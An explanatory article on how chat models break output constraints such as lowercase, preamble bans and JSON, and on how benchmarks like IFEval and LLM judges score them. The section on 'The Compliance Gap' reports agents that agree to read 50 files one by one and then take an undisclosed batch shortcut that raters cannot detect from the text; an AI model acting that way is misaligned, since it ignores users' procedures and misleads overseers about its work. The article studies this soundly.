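# How chat models break formatting and output constraints, and how evaluators should score it

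## Requests, constraints and the ways a reply can break them

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that replies to messages written in ordinary language. Users often want it to do a task, such as answering a question or drafting a letter, and to give the result in a certain form. They might ask for lowercase text, at most 50 words, French, or JSON, a text notation for data that other software can read. Models sometimes do the task but miss the form. For example, a user who asks for one word may get a whole sentence containing that word.

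A formatting lapse is mostly a nuisance to a person reading a screen. It matters more when a program reads the reply, because a single line of greeting can break a program written to accept only a JSON object. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, also rely heavily on programs to read replies, so a formatting lapse can lower a score that is supposed to measure mathematics or medical knowledge. Whether it should depends partly on why the lapse happened, and part of the reason is how developers build chat models.

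### Where the default style comes from

Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting pretrained model can do little except continue a text. Pretraining doesn't mark questions as something to answer, so after "What is the capital of Australia?" the model may produce the answer or another question, such as "What is the capital of New Zealand?", since quiz questions often come in lists.

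Instruction tuning changes this. Developers collect many instructions, each with a good reply, and continue training the model on these pairs until it reliably produces the sort of text that answers an instruction. Preference training usually follows. People, or another model, compare replies to the same prompt, and the training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores whole replies.

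In all of these stages, the model learns style as well as content. If the example replies open with a courteous line and put key terms in bold, the model learns to do the same. If raters favour long, well-organised replies, it learns to use headings and bullet points. A model's default style is the way it writes when the prompt doesn't specify a form, and a constraint very often requires the model to depart from it.

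Training a model to give more pleasing replies can also make it better at keeping to constraints, as it did with Tülu, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives Tülu's scores after each stage of training. After instruction tuning, it scored 12.4 on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges replies to open-ended requests, and 72.8 on IFEval, a benchmark of prompts whose constraints a program can check. Preference training raised the AlpacaEval score to 33.5 and the IFEval score by much less, to 81.1. A last round of reinforcement learning added about a point to each.

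Developers choose some of the default style deliberately. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of May 2024, its description of how its models should behave, had a setting called "interactive", which was on by default. When it was on, the model was to write in a talkative style and use Markdown, which marks bold, bullets and headings with asterisks and similar symbols. When it was off, the model was to keep formatting to a minimum and add nothing outside the requested content. Later models offer finer control. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* guide for developers describes a separate setting for verbosity, which defaults to "medium".

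Other habits emerge without anyone choosing them. The best-documented case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a personality option called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward signal meant to encourage that personality had scored replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" above comparable replies without them. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI says the habit transferred, and that reusing model-written replies as training examples can then entrench such a habit. Preambles such as "Sure, here it is" can presumably spread the same way, although nobody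 has published a comparable audit of them.

Default style also changes between versions. Southern reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) that the model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests developers revisit old "be concise" prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has similar advice for Claude Fable 5.1, which formats less than its predecessors. A long instruction against bullets and bold, written for an older model, can make a newer one leave out structure that the content needs.

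### Separating the request from the constraint

The request is the task the user wants done, and a constraint is a condition on the form of the reply. Pyatkin and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe a task *t* that a model must perform while adhering to one or more output constraints *c*. They built their benchmark by adding constraints to prompts that real users had written to chatbots. In one version, the user sets the task, the model replies, and the user then asks for a rewrite that satisfies the constraint.

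A rough test for a constraint is whether it can change while the task stays the same. "Summarise this article" is the same task at 50 words or at 100. An instruction to mention a keyword three times is a borderline case, since it affects what the reply is about as well as how it looks. Researchers generally count it as a constraint because a program can verify it without judging the content. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced IFEval, uses the same criterion and leaves out conditions such as "write with a funny tone", on which reasonable readers differ.

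A request can also conflict with its constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear more than once. A usable recipe has to repeat "the" and probably "mascarpone", so a model must either write a worse recipe or break the rule. Two constraints can also conflict with each other. Zhou and colleagues screened their prompts for combinations such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words.

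A violation is a reply that breaks a stated constraint, whether or not its content is right. So a reply that uses bullet points is not a violation if the prompt has no instructions about layout, even if the bullets irritate the reader.

### Kinds of violation

| Kind | What the prompt demands | A reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter case | Lowercase letters only | "The museum opens on Monday." |
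| Preamble or closing remark | The translated sentence and nothing else | "Here is the translation:" before it, or "Hope it helps." after it |
| Unrequested markup | Plain text | `**Total:** 40 euros` |
| Broken or wrapped JSON | One JSON object and nothing else | `{"age": 41` with no closing brace, or a valid object inside a code fence |
| Wrong count | Exactly three bullet points | Four bullet points |
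| Forbidden or missing word | No use of the word "very" | "It was a very good year." |
| Wrong language | German only | "The train leaves at noon." |
| Answer outside the options | "yes", "no" or "unclear" | "Probably" |

Even letter case, apparently the simplest of these constraints, is easy to break by spelling words correctly. IFEval includes the rule "No capital letters are allowed," which a single capital in a 300-word reply breaks. The rule covers names, abbreviations and the first word of every sentence, where ordinary spelling uses a capital.

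Preamble is unrequested text at the start of a reply, and closing remarks are unrequested text at the end. Both are part of the conversational style that models learn in chat training. For years, developers using Claude could avoid preamble by writing the first characters of the reply themselves and letting the model continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains that an opening brace makes the model skip the introduction and go straight to the JSON object. Anthropic dropped support for the technique with its Claude 4.6 models. It now advises developers to tell the model to "respond directly without preamble" and to strip out the occasional preamble that still appears. Anthropic evidently expects this violation to be rare now, but still to happen.

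Markup causes trouble when a reply appears somewhere that doesn't render it. A chat window turns asterisks into bold type, while a text message or a spreadsheet cell shows the asterisks. Code fences, the lines of three backticks that mark off a block of code, cause trouble when the reply goes to a program that accepts only code. Formulas can have the same problem, because recent Claude models write them by default in LaTeX, a typesetting notation full of backslashes and braces. Anthropic supplies a paragraph of instructions for users who want plain text.

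JSON in a reply can be broken or wrapped. A broken object lacks a brace or a quotation mark, so standard parsers reject it. A wrapped object is valid JSON with extra text around it, typically a code fence or a preamble, and a few lines of code can extract it. Both faults may crash the same program, so a log of crashes isn't enough to tell them apart. Developers can avoid most of these faults by using structured outputs, a feature that restricts the reply to a given schema.

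A wrong count can be off by a little or a lot, unlike most other kinds of violation. Replies of 51 and 400 words both break a 50-word limit. IFEval's length constraints use "at least", "around" or "at most", and for "around" the test writer must choose a tolerance that the user never stated.

A request can ban punctuation as well as words, and IFEval includes a ban on commas. A reply in the wrong language may answer the question fully and still be useless to the reader. Fixed options matter mainly in classification, such as when a program sorts customer messages by the label the model returns. The program has no category for a reply like "Probably", even if that may be the more honest label.

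IFEval's 25 constraint types cover most of this table but include no general ban on preamble or bold. Zhou and colleagues treat both largely as noise, computing a second, looser score after removing font marks and the first or last line of the reply. Whether a greeting is noise or a violation depends on what the prompt required.

### Five replies to one prompt

Suppose a user asks a chat model, "What is the capital of Australia? Reply with the city's name only, in lowercase letters." The question is the request. The constraints are that the reply contain only the city's name and be in lowercase. Here are five possible replies.

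| Reply | Text | Right city | Lowercase | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `canberra` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | `Canberra` | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | `Sure, here is the answer:` and, on a new line, `canberra` | Yes | No | No |
| D | `**canberra**` | Yes | Yes | Open to dispute |
| E | `sydney` | No | Yes | Yes |

Correctness and compliance are separate properties, as replies B and E show most clearly. B names the right city but breaks a constraint, while E follows every instruction on form but gives the wrong answer. The reply "Sydney", with a capital S, would be both wrong and noncompliant.

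Reply C breaks both constraints. The preamble obviously breaks "name only", but the capital S in "Sure" also breaks the lowercase rule, even though the answer itself is in lowercase. Removing the preamble would fix both violations, so a tally of broken constraints would count the preamble twice.

Reply D is the hardest to judge. In a chat window the user sees the word "canberra" in bold, and few people would say that the reply contains anything but the name. A program receives twelve characters, four of them asterisks. The prompt does not mention markup, so knowing the purpose of the constraint would settle the matter better than its literal wording can. Anthropic advises users to give the reason along with the constraint, and its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a speech engine will read the reply aloud. If the user had explained that the reply would go straight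 into a database field, D would clearly be a violation.

A scoring program that compares each reply character by character with "canberra" gives B, C, D and E zero. If the test is meant to measure knowledge of geography, only E should get zero. If it is meant to measure compliance, E should get full marks, B and C should get zero, and the right score for D is arguable.

### Three verdicts on a failed reply

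When a scorer marks a reply as failing on form, the model may have been unable to comply, since some constraints may be beyond a given model however the user phrases them. The model may also have been able to comply but failed to, as when it answers "canberra" on nine attempts and "Canberra" on the tenth. Or it may have done what the user wanted, and the scorer misread an acceptable reply.

Zhou and colleagues describe a real instance of misreading. A prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model ends it with those words but puts the sentence after "P.S." in bold. A simple search for the required string fails because of the asterisks that mark the bold, so the reply is scored as a violation. Reply D has the same structure.

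These verdicts call for different remedies. Inability is a reason to train the model further or choose another. If the model can comply but often does not, a clearer prompt or a second attempt may be enough. A misreading by the scorer means the scorer needs fixing and is not evidence against the model. One reply seldom settles which verdict is right. A model that never lowercases place names and one that usually does can both answer "Canberra", and only repeated trials, or the same constraint on an easier request, will distinguish them.

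### Em dashes and goblins in everyday use

The most public dispute over a constraint concerned the em dash. By late 2024 recruiters and LinkedIn users had begun to treat it as a sign of machine writing, and in March 2025 it acquired the name "ChatGPT hyphen", as Crick recounts in *Who will speak for the em dash?* (2026). Complaints appeared on Reddit, Instagram and OpenAI's developer forum. Mustafa Ocal, a computer scientist interviewed in Drucker's *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (2026), attributes models' frequent use of em dashes to how developers train them and how they predict text.

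ChatGPT's overuse of em dashes broke a constraint only when it continued after users had told it to stop. heise online's *Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI knew of the problem and had been unable to solve it. In November 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now comply if users put the ban in their custom instructions, a settings field whose text applies to every conversation. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* quotes him calling this a "small-but-happy win", and Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* confirms that the model had previously ignored such instructions. The default did not change, so users who gave no instruction still got the dashes.

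Through years of complaints about em dashes, ChatGPT apparently could not keep the mark out of reply after reply. Scorer error doesn't explain the complaints, since users could see the dashes. Complete inability is also hard to believe, because ChatGPT wrote many sentences without one. Ability is a matter of degree, and a model may be able to follow a constraint for a line but not for a whole page.

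In 2026, some chat models began using far fewer em dashes by default. *AI Tells* (2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared model-written and human articles on nearly 10,000 matched topics. Claude Opus 5.5 used em dashes 99% less often than Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra used them 95% less often than GPT-5. Both now use them far less than people did in articles published before ChatGPT. Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026) reports a rate for Opus 5.5 of 0.015 per 1,000 words, or about one in 67,000 words. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found a similar drop in Claude Fable 5.2, from 6.4 em dashes per reply to roughly one in every 20 replies, as the Chinese outlet 爱范儿 reported in *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026). Replies also became 43% shorter, but this explains only a small part of the drop of about 99%. Anthropic has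 not explained the change.

These measurements show how the models use em dashes when nobody forbids them, not whether they follow instructions. Graphite's prompt did not ask the models to suppress familiar signs of machine writing, and Artificial Analysis added no system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer can place before a conversation. The figures also show that banning em dashes is a nearly useless test of these models, because a model that hardly ever uses them will pass even if it ignores the instruction. Asking for exactly three em dashes would be a better test.

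OpenAI also added a constraint to Codex, its coding agent, to stop the mentions of goblins, because GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found their cause. Willison (2026) reproduces the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and extends to all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. A short program can search a reply for the listed words, but it cannot judge relevance, so it would flag a correct answer to a question about pigeons. OpenAI had the same difficulty when it searched for tic words. It identified raccoons and trolls as tics but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

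## How programs and judges detect a violation

In IFEval, every constraint has a checker, a short program that tests whether a reply satisfies it. Zhou and colleagues chose this design because human grading is slow and hard to reproduce, and a language model that grades replies may be wrong. A checker takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. Many later tests are based on this approach, so its details, including its mistakes, matter beyond IFEval.

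### Building the prompts

IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. These include rules on keywords, length, letter case and punctuation, as well as visible features such as a title in double angle brackets, a postscript or a fixed closing phrase. One type requires the model to repeat the user's prompt word for word before answering it. In a typical prompt, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires a reply of fewer than 487 words.

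Zhou and colleagues made these prompts in four steps. First, they added one to three randomly chosen constraints to each request, such as "write an essay". Because some constraints would contradict each other, they then used few-shot prompting, in which a language model sees a few worked examples before the real case, to find illogical prompts and remove them. Next, they used few-shot prompting again to have a model reword the remaining prompts, because if the wording never varied, a high score might only mean that a model copes well with one phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

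*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys 36 benchmarks of this general kind, and several build directly on IFEval. MathIF adds 15 Python-checkable constraints to mathematics problems. Multi-IF translates IFEval's prompts and extends them into multi-turn conversations. IFBench, by Pyatkin and colleagues, adds 58 constraint types that IFEval lacks. *M-IFEval*, by Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, extends the design to French, Japanese and Spanish, with some constraints specific to each language. Japanese, for example, has no capital letters, so a lowercase rule would be meaningless.

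### Three checkers

IFEval stores each prompt with the settings its checkers need. For a prompt that asks for a blog post of at least 400 words, the settings are a relation, "at least", and a number, 400. The checker counts the words in the reply and applies the relation, so 400 words pass and 399 fail. Any such program needs a rule for what counts as a word. If it splits text at hyphens and apostrophes, "well-known" and "don't" are two words each, which can change the verdict on a reply close to the limit.

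The lowercase checker requires a reply to contain no capital letters and to be in English. Digits, punctuation and asterisks have no case, so they can't violate the first condition. The language condition is less certain because the program has to estimate the language from the reply's words, and a reply that consists only of "canberra" provides very little evidence.

The JSON checker tests whether the whole reply is valid JSON. One of the JSON prompts allows "markdown ticks", meaning a code fence, so the checker has to remove the fence before it parses the rest. It doesn't look for particular fields, since the constraint doesn't specify any, so even an empty object, `{}`, would pass.

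Google Research's published evaluation script runs the checkers one at a time and adds a rule that an empty reply fails every constraint. Without that rule, a model could satisfy "no commas" by returning nothing. The script does not test whether the reply carries out the request.

### Strict and loose accuracy

The strict test runs the checker on the reply exactly as the model wrote it. For a reply *r* and a constraint *c*:

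strict(*r*, *c*) = 1 if the checker for *c* accepts *r*, and 0 otherwise.

The loose test runs the same checker on eight versions of the reply, here called T₁(*r*) to T₈(*r*), and needs only one of them to pass:

loose(*r*, *c*) = 1 if the checker for *c* accepts at least one of T₁(*r*), …, T₈(*r*), and 0 otherwise.

The program produces the eight versions by applying or skipping each of three edits: removing asterisks, deleting the first line and deleting the last line. One of the eight is the untouched reply. *IFEval*, UK Government BEIS's documentation page for the benchmark, defines the same set. The table shows what the edits leave of reply C, which has a preamble, and reply D, which is in bold.

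| Edits applied | What remains of reply C | What remains of reply D |
|---|---|---|
| None | `Sure, here is the answer:` and, on a new line, `canberra` | `**canberra**` |
| First line deleted | `canberra` | Nothing |
| Last line deleted | `Sure, here is the answer:` | Nothing |
| First and last lines deleted | Nothing | Nothing |
| Asterisks removed | Same as with no edits | `canberra` |
| Asterisks removed, first line deleted | `canberra` | Nothing |
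| Asterisks removed, last line deleted | `Sure, here is the answer:` | Nothing |
| All three edits | Nothing | Nothing |

IFEval has a checker for lowercase but none for "the city's name only". A simple one could compare the reply, ignoring letter case, with a list of Australian cities. Leaving aside the doubt about whether a program would recognise one word as English, the four replies that name the right city get these verdicts:

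| Reply | Lowercase, strict | Lowercase, loose | Name only, strict | Name only, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `canberra` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: `Canberra` | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| C: preamble, then `canberra` | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| D: `**canberra**` | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

B fails the lowercase rule on both tests because none of the edits changes a letter. C passes everything on the loose test. That seems reasonable for the lowercase rule, since the only capital was in the greeting, but it is much harder to defend for "name only". The program deleted exactly the text that the user prohibited, so the loose test can't measure compliance with a ban on preamble.

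A benchmark also has to combine the single verdicts into a score, and IFEval does this in two ways. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reply meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of single constraints met, over all prompts together. If prompt *i* has *mᵢ* constraints, and *f* stands for either the strict or the loose test, then for *N* prompts:

prompt-level accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *f*(*rᵢ*, *cᵢⱼ*)

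instruction-level accuracy = Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*(*rᵢ*, *cᵢⱼ*) / Σᵢ *mᵢ*

The product in the first formula is 1 only if every factor is 1, so a single violation costs the whole prompt.

Suppose A to D were replies to four separate prompts with two constraints each. Only A meets both constraints on the strict test, so strict prompt-level accuracy is 25%. The replies pass four of the eight strict checks, so strict instruction-level accuracy is 50%. On the loose test, prompt-level accuracy is 75% and instruction-level accuracy is 87.5%. Because the same four replies can score between 25% and 87.5% depending on the measure, an "IFEval score" means little unless its publisher specifies which of the four measures it is.

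### Errors the loose test repairs and errors it adds

A checker can fail a reply that complies, which is a false negative, or pass one that doesn't, which is a false positive. The loose test is meant to reduce false negatives. For example, it removes the asterisks from the email that failed because its required last words were in bold, so the email passes.

The same edits create false positives. Zhou and colleagues warn that deleting a line can make a reply appear to meet a word count that it broke. Suppose that the limit is 12 words and the model writes two lines:

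`The museum is in the old town, near the river.`
`It opens on Monday at nine.`

The reply has 16 words and breaks the limit. It passes the loose test because deleting the first line leaves six words, but that line was part of the answer and the user received all 16 words. The loose test can also miss violations of exact counts. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points and the model writes four, one per line, deleting the last line leaves three. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

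A less obvious problem is that the script by Google Research searches all eight versions separately for each constraint, so different versions of a reply can satisfy different constraints. Suppose a prompt demands at least 50 words, all in lowercase, and a model writes "Sure, here is your text:" on one line and then a paragraph of 47 lowercase words. The full reply meets the length rule with 52 words, and the version without the first line meets the lowercase rule. No single version meets both, but the loose test marks the whole prompt as passed.

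The loose test also leaves some false negatives. The script removes asterisks but not underscores, hash signs or backticks, which Markdown also uses. It still fails "Sure! canberra" on a single line, because deleting that line deletes the answer. A code comment describes the loose test as giving "an upper bound for following instructions". That is roughly right for ordinary greetings and bold type, but a reply can comply in substance and still fail all eight versions.

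### Scores in 2023 and since

In the second half of 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 S, the small version of PaLM 2.

| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 83.57% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07% | 46.95% | 55.76% | 59.11% |

Converted from percentages to counts, the results show that GPT-4 passed 416 of the 541 prompts on the strict test and 429 on the loose one. The clean-up therefore turned 13 of its 125 failures into passes, or about a tenth, and some of those 13 may have been false positives. For PaLM 2 S, it turned 21 of 308 failures into passes. Stray greetings and asterisks therefore explain only a small part of these failures. Most of the failed responses had the wrong count, the wrong case or a missing element, or broke the constraint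 in some other way that the three edits don't fix.

Newer models score near the maximum on IFEval. Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 95.9% on the strict prompt-level score, which means it failed about 22 prompts. They chose that measure because the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 also use it. The choice between strict and loose scoring matters less at this level, since loose scoring could add at most 4.1 points. Because the original benchmark left little room for improvement, Dong and colleagues built a harder extension, IFEval++, which tests each constraint under several slightly different prompts.

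### Prompts that were wrong from the start

Once a model fails only about twenty prompts, errors in the prompts themselves start to matter. Before running their tests, Dong and colleagues corrected faults they had found through manual review and other users' reports. These faults affected 49 prompts, about 9% of the benchmark.

| Fault | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The checker expects English, but the prompt never mentions it | 29 | A critique in capital letters only |
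| Two constraints can't both hold | 6 | Repeat a request that contains commas, and use no commas |
| The checker's settings contradict the prompt | 5 | The prompt demands the letter "o" at least six times, and the checker demands fewer than six |
| The checker requires two different responses, but the prompt doesn't state that they must differ | 4 | Two jokes about rockets |
| The prompt allows one language only but requires words from another | 3 | A joke in Swahili only, containing "thursday" and "amalgamation" |
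| The prompt allows at least five sections, but the checker requires exactly five | 1 | A rap about cities and villages |
| Typing error | 1 | "Exactly 6" asterisks, followed by seven |

They also fixed the checker that counts letters. It recognised only a to z, but one prompt required the "#" character at least four times, as in a post with four hashtags.

The largest group of faults probably has almost no effect on scores, because a model given an English prompt will usually reply in English anyway. The contradictory settings distort scores more, since they fail a reply that does what the prompt demanded and pass one that ignores it. Every model fails the six impossible prompts. If all five prompts with contradictory settings resemble the published example, a model that followed instructions perfectly would fail 11 of the original 541 prompts and score about 98%. A difference of a point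 or two between leading models on the uncorrected benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one follows instructions better.

Where the settings contradicted the prompt, Dong and colleagues rewrote the prompt to match the settings, so the corrected version requires fewer than six uses of "o". GPT-5's score therefore comes from a slightly different test than GPT-4's 2023 score. The change can explain very little of the 19-point difference between them, but it would matter if the scores were closer.

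### What an LLM judge adds

Evaluators usually check constraints that cannot be written as code, such as a polite tone, with an LLM judge, a language model that receives the prompt and the reply and decides whether the reply complies. Because a judge responds to meaning, it can accept a compliant reply whose wording nobody foresaw. It can also misread the constraint or the reply, and its verdict may change from one run to the next.

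A judge that receives only the question "Did the reply follow the instructions?" has to find the constraints, weigh them and settle on one answer. A rubric narrows the job by listing the criteria separately. InFoBench, a benchmark that Dong and colleagues survey, has a checklist for each of its 500 instructions, which a judge model uses to reach its decision. The checklist also lets a researcher see which criterion a reply failed. FoFo uses a judge for 494 prompts about specialist formats, such as medical reports, for which writing separate programs would be laborious.

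Judges do well when the criterion is exact. To screen the new prompts for IFEval++, Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini IFEval's checker code and asked it to flag prompts that didn't fit the code. In a final trial with 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, it caught 2,997. Its precision on the original 541 prompts was 90%, so about one flag in ten was wrong. They had designed the screen to flag too many prompts rather than too few, because a good prompt discarded by mistake was easy to replace.

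The same preference for caution can badly inflate a violation rate. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) studied whether a model applies a concept in the same way when it writes an answer and when it later evaluates that answer. Replies in the wrong format could have confused the results, so they had GPT-5-Pro audit 200 outputs for compliance with the formatting and structural instructions in their prompts. They told it to ignore whether the content was correct and to mark any output it was unsure about as badly formed. It flagged 37 of the 200, an apparent violation rate of 18.5%.

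Mancoridis and Hitzig then reviewed ten flagged and ten unflagged outputs themselves and found that all 20 clearly complied. They attribute the false alarms to strict readings of loosely worded instructions, such as a demand to be concise, although they placed none of the 20 in their category for borderline cases. The sample is small, so it could have missed some real violations. If eight of the 37 flags had been correct, a random draw of ten would still have missed all eight about 6% of the time. Even so, most of the 37 were very probably false alarms, and anyone who had published the 18.5% figure would have blamed the models for a problem with the judge's instructions.

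Judges also need testing. In LLMBar, an existing test, each instruction comes with two outputs, and the judge picks the better one. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, object that the better output may still violate a constraint and the worse one may satisfy them all. They built VIFBench, a set of 820 instructions and outputs labeled with the constraints, if any, that each output breaks.

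### Combining programs, judges and a logic solver

Real instructions, such as the ban on goblins in OpenAI's Codex, often mix conditions that code can check with conditions that need a judge. Su and colleagues designed a three-stage system called NSVIF for such instructions.

1. A language model lists the constraints in the prompt and expresses the relations between them as a logical formula, using connectives such as "and", "or" and "not".
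2. The system classifies each constraint as logical or semantic. For a logical constraint, such as the presence of a keyword, a model writes a short Python checker. For a semantic one, such as a positive tone, it writes a brief question for an LLM judge. If the Python code crashes, the model has three attempts to repair it, after which a judge takes over that constraint too.
3. Z3, a program that tests whether logical formulas can be true, combines the verdicts. The system reports whether the reply satisfies the whole formula and, if not, which constraint failed.

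In this notation the Codex rule becomes "the reply mentions no listed creature, or the creature is relevant to the query". The judge's opinion on relevance matters only for the few replies in which a word search finds a creature, because the formula is already true for the rest. A plain checklist handles such exceptions less well, because it treats "mentions no pigeons" as a separate requirement.

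Su and colleagues report that on VIFBench, NSVIF clearly outperformed language models that judged the whole instruction at once. Much of the advantage probably comes from leaving tasks such as counting words to Python, which does them more reliably than a language model. But a model still extracts the constraints and writes the checkers. If it reads "fewer than 50" as "at most 50", the solver will combine the resulting wrong verdict with the others. IFEval's checkers also contain errors, but they are public and stay the same across prompts, so outsiders could find and correct them. NSVIF writes new checkers for each prompt, and although it shows the code when a reply fails, somebody has to read that code to find any errors.

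### Instructions about how to do the work

All these methods examine the text of the reply, but some instructions concern the procedure, and the text may look the same whether or not the model followed them. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an AI agent to open 50 files one at a time with a particular tool and to use no scripts. The agent agrees, then summarises all 50 in a single batch call. The summary might be accurate and well formatted, and the auditor could not tell from it that the agent hadn't opened the files individually.

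The evidence is in the tool-call log, where the surrounding software records each action the model takes. Detection can be almost as simple as in IFEval, since a program only has to compare the number of files with the number of separate read operations. Shin scores sessions this way and defines the compliance gap as the share of sessions in which the model agrees to the procedure minus the share in which it follows it. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and followed the procedure in none, a gap of 100 percentage points.

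None of the six models that Shin tested followed the file-reading instruction in any of 60 sessions under the default wording. Compliance was 97% for an instruction to keep an audit trail and 4% for one to mask personal data. Removing the tools that let a model delegate the reading raised compliance with the file-reading instruction from zero to about 75%, so the models could follow the procedure but took a shortcut when one was available. These models are old, and the rates may not hold for current ones.

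Nine human raters who saw the text of the sessions but not the log correctly identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. Their agreement was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models acting as auditors identified 40% of the compliant sessions, and the best model identified 60%.

Shin goes further and argues that no observer could ever detect the gap from text alone. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a rater who sees only the text can't know more about the tool calls than the text reveals. But this makes detection impossible only if the text reveals nothing, and sometimes it reveals a good deal. Shin's own benchmark plants errors in the files, and a summary that misses an obvious one is a reason to doubt that the model read the file. When a shortcut produces the same reply as the full procedure,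 a rater can tell whether the model complied only by checking the log.

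## Which constraints models break, and how consistently

Some constraints are far harder for models than others, and an average over all constraints hides the difference. In one 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 formatted a title as required in all 50 cases, but it obeyed a rule about letter frequency in only 14 of 50.

### Failure rates by kind of constraint

Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, ran that test on function calls, in which a model returns a function's name and a value for each parameter, and other software then runs the function. Skripko wrote a constraint, such as a ban on punctuation, into the description of one parameter. The users' messages were written without regard to the constraint, so the model had to find it in the description and rework the user's words to fit.

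The benchmark, IFEval-FC, at first included rules for all-uppercase and all-lowercase text. Skripko dropped both because models often passed 90 to 100% of such cases, which made them useless for telling models apart. The published results cover 15 other types, with 50 cases each. Here are nine of them for three models:

| Constraint on the parameter | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | o4-mini, low reasoning |
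|---|---|---|---|
| Title format | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Keyword frequency | 90% | 98% | 92% |
| Word count | 94% | 82% | 78% |
| Sentence count | 84% | 82% | 78% |
| Number of commas | 52% | 56% | 82% |
| Letter frequency | 28% | 36% | 86% |
| Number of words in capitals | 20% | 76% | 90% |
| Prescribed spacing | 8% | 88% | 98% |
| Valid JSON | 68% | 58% | 0% |

A constraint that is hard for one model can be easy for another. Opus 4.1 nearly always broke the spacing rule, while o4-mini almost never did. Newer models also aren't always better. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is older and smaller than Opus 4.1, passed 78% of the cases on words in capitals.

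Lack of ability almost certainly doesn't explain o4-mini's zero on JSON, since the model can write JSON and followed much odder rules. All three versions of GigaChat, a Russian model, also scored zero. Failure in all 50 cases looks more like one systematic misreading, by the model or in the scoring, than 50 separate slips.

No model passed more than 80% of IFEval-FC overall. This result probably exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Skripko removed tasks that were easy for a group of models.

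Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, chose constraints closer to office work. Their benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, product reviews, FAQ entries and internal memos. Each prompt has between one and 20 constraints from a pool of 21. They tested seven models in November 2025, and the results for eight of the constraints show the range:

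| Constraint | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive language | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A given tone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| JSON reply | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| No use of given keywords | 82% | 81% | 91% | 75% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
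| Paragraphs of 2 to 4 sentences | 87% | 88% | 62% | 91% | 87% | 64% | 82% |
| No unsupported superlatives | 73% | 69% | 79% | 73% | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| Readability score of 70 to 80 | 77% | 81% | 68% | 78% | 42% | 54% | 60% |
| Body in lists, with dashes only | 97% | 99% | 34% | 75% | 7% | 42% | 66% |

The style scores are nearly perfect, but they are weak evidence that models follow style instructions. A marketing email is usually positive whether or not the prompt includes that instruction. The scoring was also lenient. GPT-4o-mini scored compliance with the rules on tone, purpose and clarity on a scale where 5 out of 10 meant "neutral", and Purpura and colleagues counted 5 or higher as a pass. They applied the same halfway threshold to scores from the programs that checked form, so a nearly valid JSON object could get partial credit and pass, as could a reply in which only half the sentences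 were short enough.

The rule on lists produced the widest spread in pass rates, from 7% to 99%. The rule covered only the body of the text, but its checker calculated the share of lines in the whole text that began with a dash, so an email's greeting and sign-off counted against it. Some models may have lost a few passes this way, but the two Llama models scored at least 97% under the same checker, so most of the spread must come from differences between the models.

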